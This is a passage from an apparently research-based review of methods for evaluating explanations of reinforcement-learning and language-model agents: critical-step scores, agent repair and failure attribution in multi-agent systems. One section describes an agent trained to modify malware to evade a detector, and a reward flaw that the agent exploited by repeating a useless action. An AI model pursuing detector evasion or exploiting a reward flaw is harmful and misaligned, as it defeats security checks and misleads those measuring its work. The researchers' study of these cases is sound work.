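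Criticality depends on n, the number of random actions in a row. In the two-robot task, step 1 has a criticality of 0 for one random action per robot but 5 for two, because the second falls on step 2. A single action is better for locating the decisive step, while several in a row show how quickly things go wrong if the agent keeps making mistakes.

True criticality is too slow to compute while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues use it to calibrate a quick score based on the gap between the agent's best and worst actions. They convert that score into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can probably take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of steps with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses, compared with the 5% we would expect by chance. The other 53% of losses happened at steps with larger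 margins, which a test of only the top-ranked steps would have missed.

### Random actions are only one kind of failure

Random actions are a reasonable way to test what would happen if the agent malfunctioned completely, but they don't show that the same steps would matter if something else went wrong. They also favour StateMask and EMAI, which learn by randomising actions. Similarly, the saliency maps that Huber and colleagues compared did best when the test damaged the screen in the same way as the method that produced the map.

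Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, look at small errors instead. They study robots that learned by imitating people, and define a state's criticality as the most damage that a slightly wrong movement could do:

C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a)

Here, a is the demonstrated action, δ is an error within a fixed limit, and F is a learned score that rises as failure becomes more likely. The maximum is over all allowed errors. A second policy, trained to make the robot fail, searches for the worst error.

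In one demonstration of a robot picking up a hammer, this score was highest just before the grasp, when the gripper was lining up with the handle. The gap between the best and average Q-values, which Huang and colleagues use to find critical states, peaked instead when the robot was in contact with objects. One demonstration can't show which measure is better in general, but it shows that the moments when a robot is vulnerable to small errors can differ from those when it is most sensitive to arbitrary actions.

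Random actions also take the agent to places it would never normally go. Guo and colleagues avoid impossible situations by using the game to simulate what happens next, but a possible situation can still be unfamiliar to the agent. If a humanoid robot moves at random for any 20 consecutive steps, it will probably fall over. Every such run of steps then looks decisive, because the test measures how badly the robot recovers as well as how much its original actions mattered.

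Tests of explanations for image classifiers have the same difficulty. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd explanation method that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

The best response is to repeat the test with several replacements, such as a random action, the previous action again, the agent's second choice and a small error. If a step ranks highly with all of them, it probably matters for most purposes. If it ranks highly with only one, the report should name that replacement. It also helps to keep the disturbed runs short.

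### Does the ranking hold in new episodes?

A ranking can fit the episodes it came from without being true of the agent in general. EDGE's fidelity test can't detect this, because it replays the same episodes the method explained. Several papers also include experiments, called adversarial attacks, that try to make the agent lose by interfering at the steps or agents an explanation marks as important. If the interference happens in new episodes, the experiment also tests whether the explanation generalises.

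Guo and colleagues' experiment with 500 new games was a test of this kind. Interfering at the steps EDGE picked lowered the win rate most in all three games. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test for StateMask over 500 episodes per game, interfering at 10%, 20% or 30% of steps. The table shows how far the win rate fell, in percentage points. "Best other" is whichever of EDGE, Value-max and the lazy gap lowered the win rate most.

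| Game | StateMask, 10% of steps | Best other, 10% | StateMask, 30% of steps | Best other, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 88.7 | 18.9 | 98.3 | 42.7 |
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 86.9 | 71.1 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 77.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 28.9 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 | 25.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 28.4 | 28.3 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
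| Tic-Tac-Toe | 17.2 | 8.1 | 42.9 | 25.1 |

The results for Breakthrough and Pong are strong evidence that StateMask's ranking carries over to new games. In Kick-And-Defend, the ranking did no better than the lazy gap.

Randomising the agent's actions at 30% of steps is a less informative test than randomising them at fewer steps. In StarCraft II, it lowered the win rate by exactly 97.0 points in every run for all four methods. An agent that acts at random almost a third of the time may lose whichever steps are chosen, in which case the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Randomising the same number of steps chosen by chance would have shown whether this was the case, but neither paper reports doing so.

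Comparing numbers from different papers is also risky. In the EDGE paper, randomising 30 of 200 steps in You-Shall-Not-Pass reduced the agent's performance by 35.1 points. In the StateMask paper, randomising the steps EDGE picked in the same game reduced it by only 6.9 points at 20% of steps and 11.7 at 30%. The papers may have selected steps differently or trained EDGE on different data. A new method should therefore be run alongside the old ones, on the same agent and episodes.

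Chen and colleagues' attack on teams is a better check in one respect, because it adds noise to an agent's observations and EMAI never trained on such noise. But it doesn't include a randomly chosen agent for comparison either, although the fidelity test in the same paper does.

### How much could be chance?

Guo et al. and Cheng et al. each repeated their experiments three times, which is common in this field. A 95% confidence interval from three runs extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, compared with about 0.7 from ten runs.

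This makes some of the leads in the table much less convincing. In StarCraft II, at 10% of steps, StateMask's average of 83.0 has a standard deviation of 7.2 and a confidence interval from about 65 to 100. Value-max's interval is from about 63 to 91, so we can't tell from three runs which is better. But in Pong, the 22-point lead over EDGE is far larger than the variation between runs.

Readers also need to know what the standard deviation describes. In a navigation task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, Chen and colleagues report that the attack lowered the reward by 23.6 when EMAI chose the agents and by 18.1 for the next best method, both with standard deviations of more than 7. EMAI's lead is clear if these describe the variation between 500 episodes, but it could easily be chance if they describe the variation between a few repeated runs. The table doesn't specify which. Papers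 should report both, since more episodes reduce the noise in the games but don't show how much the ranking would change if we trained the explanation method again.

Tuning can also inflate a score. Maliha and Hougen tried five thresholds for MAGIC-MASK's mask in Connect 4, with fidelity ranging from 0.83 to 0.91, and chose the one that scored highest. That is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but the highest score will tend to be a little too high, so the final score should come from episodes that were not used to choose the threshold.

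Comparing explanations with random ones is an easy safeguard. When Huber and colleagues measured the advantage on screens filled with random pixels, random saliency maps had the highest average in two of the four games. In Space Invaders, they scored 0.89 and the best real map scored 0.87. The scores varied so much between screens that the two are effectively tied, but without the random maps, 0.87 would have looked like a good result.

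Cases with known answers are better still, because they test the explanation directly. Greydanus and colleagues did this for saliency maps by adding hint pixels to the screen. To test step-level methods, we could make the simulator ignore the agent's actions for part of an episode. Those steps can't matter, so a good method should give them scores near zero. To test agent-level methods, we could add a team member whose actions have no effect. The two-robot task and its variants are also small enough to run as tests, and they include known difficult cases, such as two robots that can replace each other.

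### Testing an explanation of the agent's reasons

A perfect score on these tests of steps and agents wouldn't show why the agent acted. Randomising A's action at step 2 lowers the average return by 5 whether A presses because the lamp is on or would press anyway. To tell these two cases apart, we have to change the lamp, much as Atrey and colleagues edited Atari games.

Some papers use "fidelity" differently, to mean how often a readable copy of the agent chooses the same action as the original. *ReShap* (2026) defines it as the percentage of states in which the two agree. This is easy to measure but treats every state as equally important. A copy of A that presses at steps 1 and 3 but waits at step 2 agrees with A two thirds of the time, but the team earns nothing.

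Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, check for this by also putting the copy in control. Their method lists the conditions under which an agent tends to take each action, such as "speed is high", and converts them into rules. In CartPole, the rules matched the agent's recorded actions 73% of the time on average, but when the rules chose the actions, they earned only 17% of the highest reward recorded in that environment. Each wrong action changes the next state, so a copy that makes occasional mistakes can soon reach states the agent would have avoided. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) makes the related point that evaluation frameworks designed for static prediction tasks don't transfer directly to agents in changing environments.

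A stricter test is whether an explanation predicts what the agent will do in situations where it hasn't been observed. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this around Crafter, an open-world survival game. They trained three agents: one rewarded for finding diamonds, one rewarded for collecting items and one penalized for attacking monsters. For each of 41 questions about an agent, a language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions of the form "if we change this part of the state, the agent will do that". The benchmark then makes each change, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions.

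The language model proposes the tests, but the agent's actual behaviour determines the score. The table shows averages over three runs and a separate rating of how well written each explanation was.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of standard explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model with a simple prompt | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that plans its use of the tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
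| The same, with each claim checked against the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language models turned the tools' output into excellent prose without making it more accurate. Kim and colleagues' own method, FAX, did help. It splits a draft explanation into claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent before the user sees them. For example, if the draft says that an agent made a pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft, without testing it, scored only 0.18.

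FAX has the same kind of advantage here that StateMask has in its own test, because both FAX and the benchmark check claims by editing states. The predictions used to test an explanation also depend on what it claims, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get an easier test. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with a rating of how informative the explanation is. Another option would be to add a fixed set of edited states, the same for every explanation, and ask the evaluator to predict the agent's action in each one.

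## Use the explanation to repair the agent or inform a person

An explanation that correctly identifies the steps or agents behind a defeat should make it easier to prevent the next one. EDGE, StateMask, RICE and EMAI all include repair procedures that try to do this. EDGE and EMAI replace some of the agent's actions while it runs and leave its policy unchanged. StateMask and RICE retrain the policy, which requires access to its weights. The old explanation may no longer be true of the retrained agent.

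### Replace bad actions while the agent runs

For EDGE, Guo and colleagues build a look-up table of better actions:

1. Collect episodes that the agent lost, and find the top five consecutive critical steps in each.
2. Replay each episode ten times, with random actions at those steps.
3. Whenever a replay ends in a win, save the states and the random actions.
4. In new games, use the saved action if the current state is in the table. Otherwise, let the agent choose.

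In games with continuous states, a state counts as being in the table if its total difference from a saved state is less than 0.0001.

Over 500 games, the repair raised the agent's win rate by 2.75 percentage points in Pong (with a spread of 0.65 over three runs), 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass (0.32) and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend (0.13). When Rationale Net chose the steps instead, the gain in Kick-And-Defend was the same, but the win rate in Pong fell by 3.66 points (1.35).

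A repair can do harm because the same state may come up in a game the agent was about to win. Guo and colleagues found that a larger table fixes more defeats but also spoils more wins. With 20 replays per episode, EDGE's gain in Pong rose to 4.84 points, but with 30 it fell to 0.80. They also tried using the saved action only 14% of the time in Pong. This roughly halved the damage from Rationale Net's table but also halved EDGE's gain.

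If the game is partly random, one of ten replays could also win by luck, and its new actions would go into the table even though they did nothing to help. Testing each saved action several more times would catch many of these cases.

EMAI's repair takes its replacement actions from the team's own high-reward episodes. Chen and colleagues save what the most important agents observed and did in those episodes. At each step of a new episode, they look for the saved observation most similar to what the top-ranked agent currently observes. If it is similar enough, the agent takes the action saved with it. The table shows the average change in the team's reward, with standard deviations in brackets, for EMAI, StateMask, value-based scores and gradient-based scores.

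| Task | EMAI | Best other method | Worst other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, mixed units | +0.75 (0.24) | +0.37 (0.13) | +0.19 (0.17) |
| StarCraft II, 27 agents | +1.11 (0.12) | +0.90 (0.22) | +0.84 (0.18) |
| StarCraft II, 8 agents | +0.92 (0.56) | +0.71 (0.41) | +0.26 (0.51) |
| Football, counter-attack | +1.44 (0.50) | +0.07 (0.64) | −0.63 (0.64) |
| Football, three against one | +0.33 (0.41) | +0.03 (0.42) | −0.09 (0.46) |
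| Navigation, spreading out | +12.57 (0.77) | +10.56 (1.39) | +8.03 (1.24) |
| Navigation, with communication | +0.72 (1.11) | +0.24 (1.04) | +0.13 (1.06) |

EMAI had the largest gain in every task, but in two tasks the gain was smaller than its standard deviation. As with the attack results, the paper doesn't specify what the standard deviation measures, so it is hard to tell how reliable these two gains are. In the task where agents spread out, even the worst method achieved almost two thirds of EMAI's gain, so most of the benefit there probably came from the replacement actions rather than the choice of agent. Replacing a randomly chosen agent's actions would have been a useful comparison.

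Copying one agent's action from a successful episode can also disrupt a team's coordination. Suppose two robots have to meet at a door, and in their best episodes they met at the left door half the time and the right door the other half. Sending one robot left will fail if its teammate is heading right.

### Retrain from the critical steps

StateMask repairs an agent by giving it more practice at critical steps. Cheng and colleagues find the most critical sequence of steps in each recorded episode, replay the episode up to the start of that sequence, and continue training the agent from there to the end of the game. The table shows the gain in win rate in percentage points, with standard deviations over three runs. "Best other" is the largest gain among EDGE, Value-max and the lazy gap.

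| Agent | StateMask | Best other |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, well trained | 1.87 (0.12) | 1.47 (0.12) |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass, well trained | 2.42 (0.18) | 1.07 (0.12) |
| Connect 4, well trained | 2.40 (0.20) | 2.00 (0.00) |
| DouDizhu, well trained | 0.47 (0.12) | 0.20 (0.00) |
| Pong, half trained | 13.60 (1.22) | 12.00 (1.24) |
| Kick-And-Defend, weaker agent | 10.26 (0.62) | 8.43 (0.24) |
| Connect 4, half trained | 37.60 (1.66) | 36.20 (2.20) |
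| Breakthrough, half trained | 69.00 (3.07) | 68.80 (3.26) |

The gains for well-trained agents are small, partly because they had little room to improve. The Pong agent already won 90.6% of its points, so a gain of 1.87 percentage points removed about a fifth of its losses.

The standard deviations are also surprisingly small. If an agent wins about 90% of 500 independent games, its number of wins should have a standard deviation of about 6.5 games across runs. A standard deviation of 0.12 points is only 0.6 of a game. The three runs may therefore have used nearly the same games. If so, the figures in brackets don't measure how much the gain would vary in new games.

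The large gains for half-trained agents are weak evidence for StateMask, because these agents would probably improve with any further training. In Breakthrough, all four methods raised the win rate by 65.8 to 69.0 points. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare these gains with those from ordinary training or from practice from randomly chosen steps.

They also tried EDGE's look-up table on two of the games. In Kick-And-Defend, it gained nothing, whichever method chose the steps. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, it gained at most 0.75 points, and nothing when EDGE chose the steps, whereas Guo and colleagues reported a gain of 2.91. A look-up table's success therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the setup.

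### Mix critical and ordinary starting states

An agent that practises only from critical states may get worse at the rest of the episode. It may also keep repeating the habits that led to its mistakes. RICE, by Cheng and colleagues, tries to fix both problems:

1. With probability p, run the agent for an episode, use the mask network to find the most critical state, and reset the simulator to it. Otherwise, start the episode normally.
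2. Let the agent play from there, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. Update the policy with PPO and repeat.

The reward, including the bonus, is

R′ = R + λ [f(s′) − g(s′)]²

where s′ is the next state and λ sets the size of the bonus. The network f has random weights that never change, and g learns to predict its output. The prediction is poor in states the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is high there and fades as those states become familiar.

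Cheng and colleagues tested each part of this procedure on an agent that modifies malware to evade a detector. The table shows how often the agent succeeded in 500 runs.

| Further training | Starting point in the test | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 33.8% |
| Ordinary training | Normal | 38.8% |
| From critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| From critical states only | Normal | 36.2% |
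| From a mixture of starting states | Normal | 58.4% |
| From a mixture, with the bonus | Normal | 68.2% |

They see the fall from 50.8% to 36.2% as evidence of overfitting. But a critical state may be an easier place to start, and they don't report how well the original agent did from there. The mixed-start result is stronger evidence, because it comes from the normal starting point. The agents' actions also support the overfitting explanation. After training from critical states only, 99% of the agent's actions in normal runs changed the file's timestamp. The original agent had almost always added bytes to unused space in the file. After training from a mixture, the agent often used both.

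There is also a theoretical argument for the mixture. At one point in their proof, Cheng and colleagues have the bound

gap ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × max [d*(s) / μ(s)]

The gap is the difference in expected return between the best policy and the retrained one. ε limits how much the retrained policy could still gain by changing a single action. The maximum is over all states, d*(s) is how often the best policy visits state s, and μ(s) is how often training starts there. If training never starts in a state the best policy visits, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Including the normal starting states among the training starts prevents this at the beginning of the episode.

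However, the proof then drops the normal starting states from μ. The final bound gets tighter as the share of critical states rises to 100%, so it doesn't show that a mixture is better than critical states alone. The experiments are more convincing evidence for a mixture. Across eight tasks, starting from critical states in 25% or 50% of episodes generally worked best, and using only one kind of starting state worked worse.

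The next table gives average rewards, with standard deviations, for five of the tasks. For the malware task, the figure is the evasion rate. Higher is better in all five. "Random states" is RICE with randomly chosen states instead of the critical ones.

| Task | Before | Ordinary training | Critical states only | Random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.30 (2.25) | 13.37 (3.10) | 7.62 (1.77) | 11.72 (1.77) | 17.03 (1.65) |
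| Network defence | −23.64 (0.27) | −23.58 (0.37) | −26.98 (0.84) | −25.94 (2.34) | −20.02 (0.32) |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 (0.24) | 14.93 (0.45) | 14.53 (0.33) | 15.09 (0.28) | 16.56 (0.63) |
| Malware | 42.20 (6.86) | 49.33 (8.59) | 50.13 (8.14) | 48.60 (7.60) | 57.53 (8.71) |
| Walking robot | 3,769 (19) | 3,966 (9) | 3,967 (3) | 3,970 (6) | 3,983 (3) |

Training only from critical states made the driving and network-defence agents worse. RICE improved both, and it did better than using random states, which suggests that the explanation caused much of the improvement. For the walking robot, ordinary training gave 92% of RICE's gain. In the malware task, RICE's advantage over ordinary training was about as large as the standard deviations, so that advantage is less certain.

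RICE needs an agent that already reaches most of the useful states. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, the agent stayed near its starting point even after a million training steps. The critical states were therefore of no use, and RICE did no better than the exploration bonus alone. Cheng and colleagues also note that the agent may already act correctly in a critical state. For example, Robot A's press at step 2 is critical but already correct, so more practice there would not help.

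### A fault that a person found

In the malware task, the explanation also helped Cheng and colleagues find a mistake in the reward. The agent sometimes packed the same file several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but RICE's mask network gave high importance only to the first attempt. They therefore checked the environment's reward calculation, which compared the detector's current score with its score at the start of the episode rather than at the previous step, so useless repetition could keep earning reward. Most of the intermediate rewards were also close to zero.

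The researchers corrected the comparison, tripled the intermediate rewards and trained an agent with the new reward. Its evasion rate was 72.0%, up from 42.2% under the old reward. The explanation led to a repair that retraining alone would have missed. But the people who found the fault had also developed the explanation method, so it's unclear whether other developers would have found it.

### Which agent would you trust?

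To find out whether explanations help other people, Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students about two agents that played Breakout. They had trained both agents to copy an expert, one with hint pixels that showed the expert's move and the other with random values in those pixels. Both played at least as well as human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour.

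The students first watched ordinary videos of the agents, then the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they chose the agent they thought had the more robust strategy. The correct choice was the agent without useful hints.

| Answer | Video only | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without useful hints (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

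With the maps, the number of students who chose the right agent rose from 11 to 18 out of 31. Without the maps, 67.7% of students said the hint-reading agent mainly used the ball, and with them, the same percentage said it mainly used the hint pixels. The question has a known answer, so this is evidence that the maps helped people find a fault. But every student saw the maps second, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the videos again. The fault was also unusually easy to see on a map, and 13 students still didn't choose the right agent.

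Huang and colleagues also tested whether seeing critical states from a driving task helped people judge agents better. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports that seeing these states led Huang's participants to place more trust in the agent that had trained for longer. This is better than a general increase in trust, which could be dangerous if the agent is poor.

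### Preferring an explanation and being helped by it

To evaluate StateMask, Cheng and colleagues asked 41 people to watch videos of Kick-And-Defend and choose which of four explanations best matched their intuition. StateMask was chosen by 71% for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues surveyed 36 people about EMAI and reported that 75% found its explanations closer to human intuition and 58% thought it helped identify flaws in the team's strategy.

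Both papers conclude that their method is better at helping people understand agents, but neither survey tested this, because participants did not have to predict what an agent would do or find an actual flaw. Participants' expertise also varied widely in the StateMask survey, where 20% had never heard of explainable reinforcement learning and 29% were experts or had published on it.

An explanation can match people's intuition because it shows what they expected to see. In the two-robot task, an observer would see the team earn its reward when B walks through the door, so an explanation that highlights only that step would look right even though it leaves out A's press. People may also reject a correct explanation if the agent works in a way they didn't expect. This is when they most need an explanation, so agreement with intuition is a particularly poor measure for finding faults.

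Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, likewise used a survey of perceived explainability to evaluate strategies extracted from StarCraft teams. Such ratings help check whether people can follow an explanation, but they don't show whether what people learn from it is true.

Anderson and colleagues measured understanding more directly. They divided 124 people without AI training into four groups, which watched an agent play a simple strategy game with 14 decisions. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Participants predicted the agent's next action at each decision and described at the end how they thought the agent worked.

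Only the group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. But that group reported a disproportionately high mental workload, and in some situations its predictions were worse than those of every other group. So the same explanation can improve someone's general understanding of an agent but make it harder to predict a particular action. The reward bars also require an agent trained with separate reward types, so an outsider usually couldn't produce them.

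User studies have also tested HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which show clips of an agent in important states. *Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combined the clips with a breakdown of the expected reward and found significant benefits from each in two user studies. Other researchers added saliency maps to the clips and separately measured people's understanding, their ability to pick the better agent and their satisfaction. Separate measures are useful because a person can be satisfied with a summary and still choose the wrong agent.

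Clips of normal play also may not show how an agent behaves when conditions change. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Counterfactual Trajectories* addresses this by steering the agent into unfamiliar states and showing what it does there. Users scored better with this method than with baseline methods on one of two agent-validation tasks, so the benefit seems to depend on the task.

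A better test of an explanation would give one group the real explanation and another a convincing but random one. Both groups would then predict what the agent does after a change, or look for a fault that the researchers had planted. The random explanation matters because any highlighting might make people watch more carefully. If people are right 50% of the time with the random explanation and 70% with the real one, a study that asks each person one question would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The StateMask, EMAI and hint-pixel surveys had far fewer participants, although asking each person several questions would reduce the number needed.

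## Apply the three questions to language-model agents

A language-model agent does a task by writing messages and calling tools, for example to search the web, edit a file or issue a refund. Most people use one through an interface, where they can read its messages and tool calls, and perhaps send it new prompts, but can't see the model's weights. The same three questions apply, with the prompt taking the place of the observation.

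The methods have to change, though, because a random string of words is meaningless, whereas a random action in Pong is still a legal move. Reruns also take more compute because each step is a call to a large model. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studied failed runs that averaged 66 steps. Replacing each step of a run that long 100 times, and continuing to the end each time, would take about 220,000 model calls.

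A language-model agent's log is readable, and it often contains the agent's plan, the information it found and its stated reasons. Researchers therefore either correct or resample a step and rerun the task, or ask another model to judge the log without a rerun.

### What to use instead of a random action

Suppose robot A is a language-model agent that waited when it should have pressed the switch. We can correct the step by replacing the wait with a press, which shows whether pressing the switch would have made the task succeed. We can also resample the step by running the same model again from the same point, to see whether the agent would usually have acted differently.

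If A normally presses 90% of the time, the wait was bad luck, and resampling will usually produce a press instead. If A always waits in that situation, resampling changes nothing and the step looks unimportant. COMA's advantage is 0 for a deterministic policy for the same reason. So resampling is a poor way to find mistakes an agent makes every time.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, we can edit the text the agent reads. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists four kinds of edit: repairing an earlier error, attributing the same words to a different source, substituting neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error. They cite an experiment in which models read identically worded wrong claims either as their own earlier reasoning or as messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. The models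 explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented as messages.

However, editing the history doesn't change the environment. If we delete the record of A's wait, the switch is still unpressed. When an error has altered a file or a database, we have to go back to before the error to measure its full effect.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest:

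t* = the smallest t for which correcting the action at step t brings success

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

These definitions can give different answers. Suppose pressing at either step 1 or step 2 opens the door, and A waits at both. Correcting step 1 would open the door, so the answer under the earliest-correction definition is step 1. But A could still have pressed at step 2, so the answer under the inevitable-failure definition is step 2. The first definition is useful for stopping the mistake from arising, and the second for deciding where to add a last check.

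Which agent is at fault can also depend on the definition. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under the earliest-correction definition, the first agent is at fault. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could have recovered until then.

Neither definition is easy to apply. Failure is rarely strictly inevitable, because a language model could in principle do almost anything at its next step, so people have to judge which recoveries the team was responsible for making. Zhang and colleagues' definition depends on what happens after the correction, when later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means correcting all the later mistakes too, the first mistake in a run will nearly always count as decisive. If it means letting the same agents continue, a later mistake could still make the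 task fail.

Sometimes no single correction fixes a failure. In the original two-robot task, if A waits at step 2 and B stays put at step 3, correcting either action alone still earns nothing. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the correction that reduces the failure most. That helps when a task gives partial credit, but here both corrections earn zero, so this rule can't separate them.

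### Asking a model to read the log

Most of this work starts from Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches and other tools. An algorithm assembled a separate team of agents for each of 126 logs, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

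Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are careful judgements about what a correction would have done, but the experts did not rerun the tasks to check.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, search the logs for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The table averages the results for the two kinds of team, with and without the correct answer to the question.

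| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Judges that read the whole log identified the right agent more often than those using other methods, but they were the least accurate at identifying the right step and did worse than chance. A judge can name the right agent for the wrong reason, since one agent may take dozens of steps. Both tasks were harder with long logs, and step accuracy was close to zero for the longest ones.

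In aggregate, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often across the Magentic-One logs. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use this result, even though the individual diagnoses are unreliable.

### What a fuller log adds

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. For example, an agent that violates a constraint may have overlooked it or never received it.

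The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. One of these systems is a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use components count separately. A small program placed between the agents and the model recorded every prompt and response. The next table shows how well a GPT-4o judge did when it could search the log for details.

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
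|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log, with inputs and system design | 66% | 30% |
| Full log, with partial reruns | 67% | 33% |

Fuller logs helped much more with identifying the decisive step than with identifying the responsible agent. Knowing the agents' roles often narrows down who was responsible, but finding the exact step requires knowing what input each agent received. Early mistakes were harder to find. In Magentic-One, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, perhaps because a bad plan causes no visible trouble until later.

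The partial reruns tested up to three suspected steps. At each one, the method changed the prompt to steer the agent away from the mistake, then compared the next three steps with the judge's own prediction of correct behaviour. This can show that the agent's behaviour improved locally, but not that the task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because longer reruns introduced more unrelated variation and often failed for other reasons.

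Their scores aren't directly comparable with those from Who&When, because the labels follow different definitions. A judge that correctly finds the last chance to recover would be marked wrong on Who&When whenever an earlier correction would also have worked. A user who sees only an agent's messages is closest to the first row of the table.

### Following the error through the log

Several 2026 methods give the judge more structure. CHIEF (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*) turns the log into a graph. It divides the task into subtasks, records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links steps that pass information to each other. A model then describes what success would look like for each subtask. The method works backwards from the failure, looking first for subtasks that fell short and then for the agents and steps responsible. It also checks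 whether an error came from an earlier step and whether the team later corrected it.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EMFA, a method that starts from the step where the failure became visible. It traces the information used in that step back to its sources, then follows it forward, marking where an error entered, spread or disappeared. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These searches produce at most four candidate steps, and a model chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have made the task succeed.

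The table gives accuracy on Who&When, as listed by Liao and colleagues, for judges that don't know the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
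| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

Both methods are far better than simply giving a model the log. The difference between them is less clear, because EMFA's 3.4-point lead in step accuracy on the 58 Magentic-One logs amounts to only two logs. Looking for loops seems to matter for the generated teams, where EMFA's step accuracy fell to 33.3% without it. EMFA also did better with GPT-4o than with three newer open models, which may mean that its prompts and rules suit GPT-4o.

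Liao and colleagues call the last stage counterfactual verification, but they state that a model assesses the repairs and nobody replays the environment. DCFA also has a model write corrected steps and simulate what would follow. These methods have become much better at matching the experts' labels, but both the labels and the predictions are still judgements about what would have happened in runs that nobody carried out.

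### High scores without checking the steps

Trained judges can score higher still. ASCon (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) learns representations of steps and agents from labelled failures. On the TracerTraj dataset, it identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%, compared with 59.7% and 20.5% for a model given the whole log at once.

A trained judge might learn features of the dataset instead of how to find mistakes. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested for this on Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose creators inserted an error into each run. In 311 runs of a text-game agent, a simple word-based classifier found every inserted error, even though it read one step at a time and so couldn't have compared a claim with earlier events. GPT-4.1, which could make that comparison, found 58.8% of the errors.

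An even simpler clue was that, in all but one of these runs, the log contained no reasoning after the inserted error. Judges trained on the labels found 99.7% to 100% of the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning to the later steps. The accuracy of untrained judges fell by at most 9 points. The trained judges had evidently learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped. Xu and Gao did not test ASCon, so it is unclear how much of its lead would remain after a similar change.

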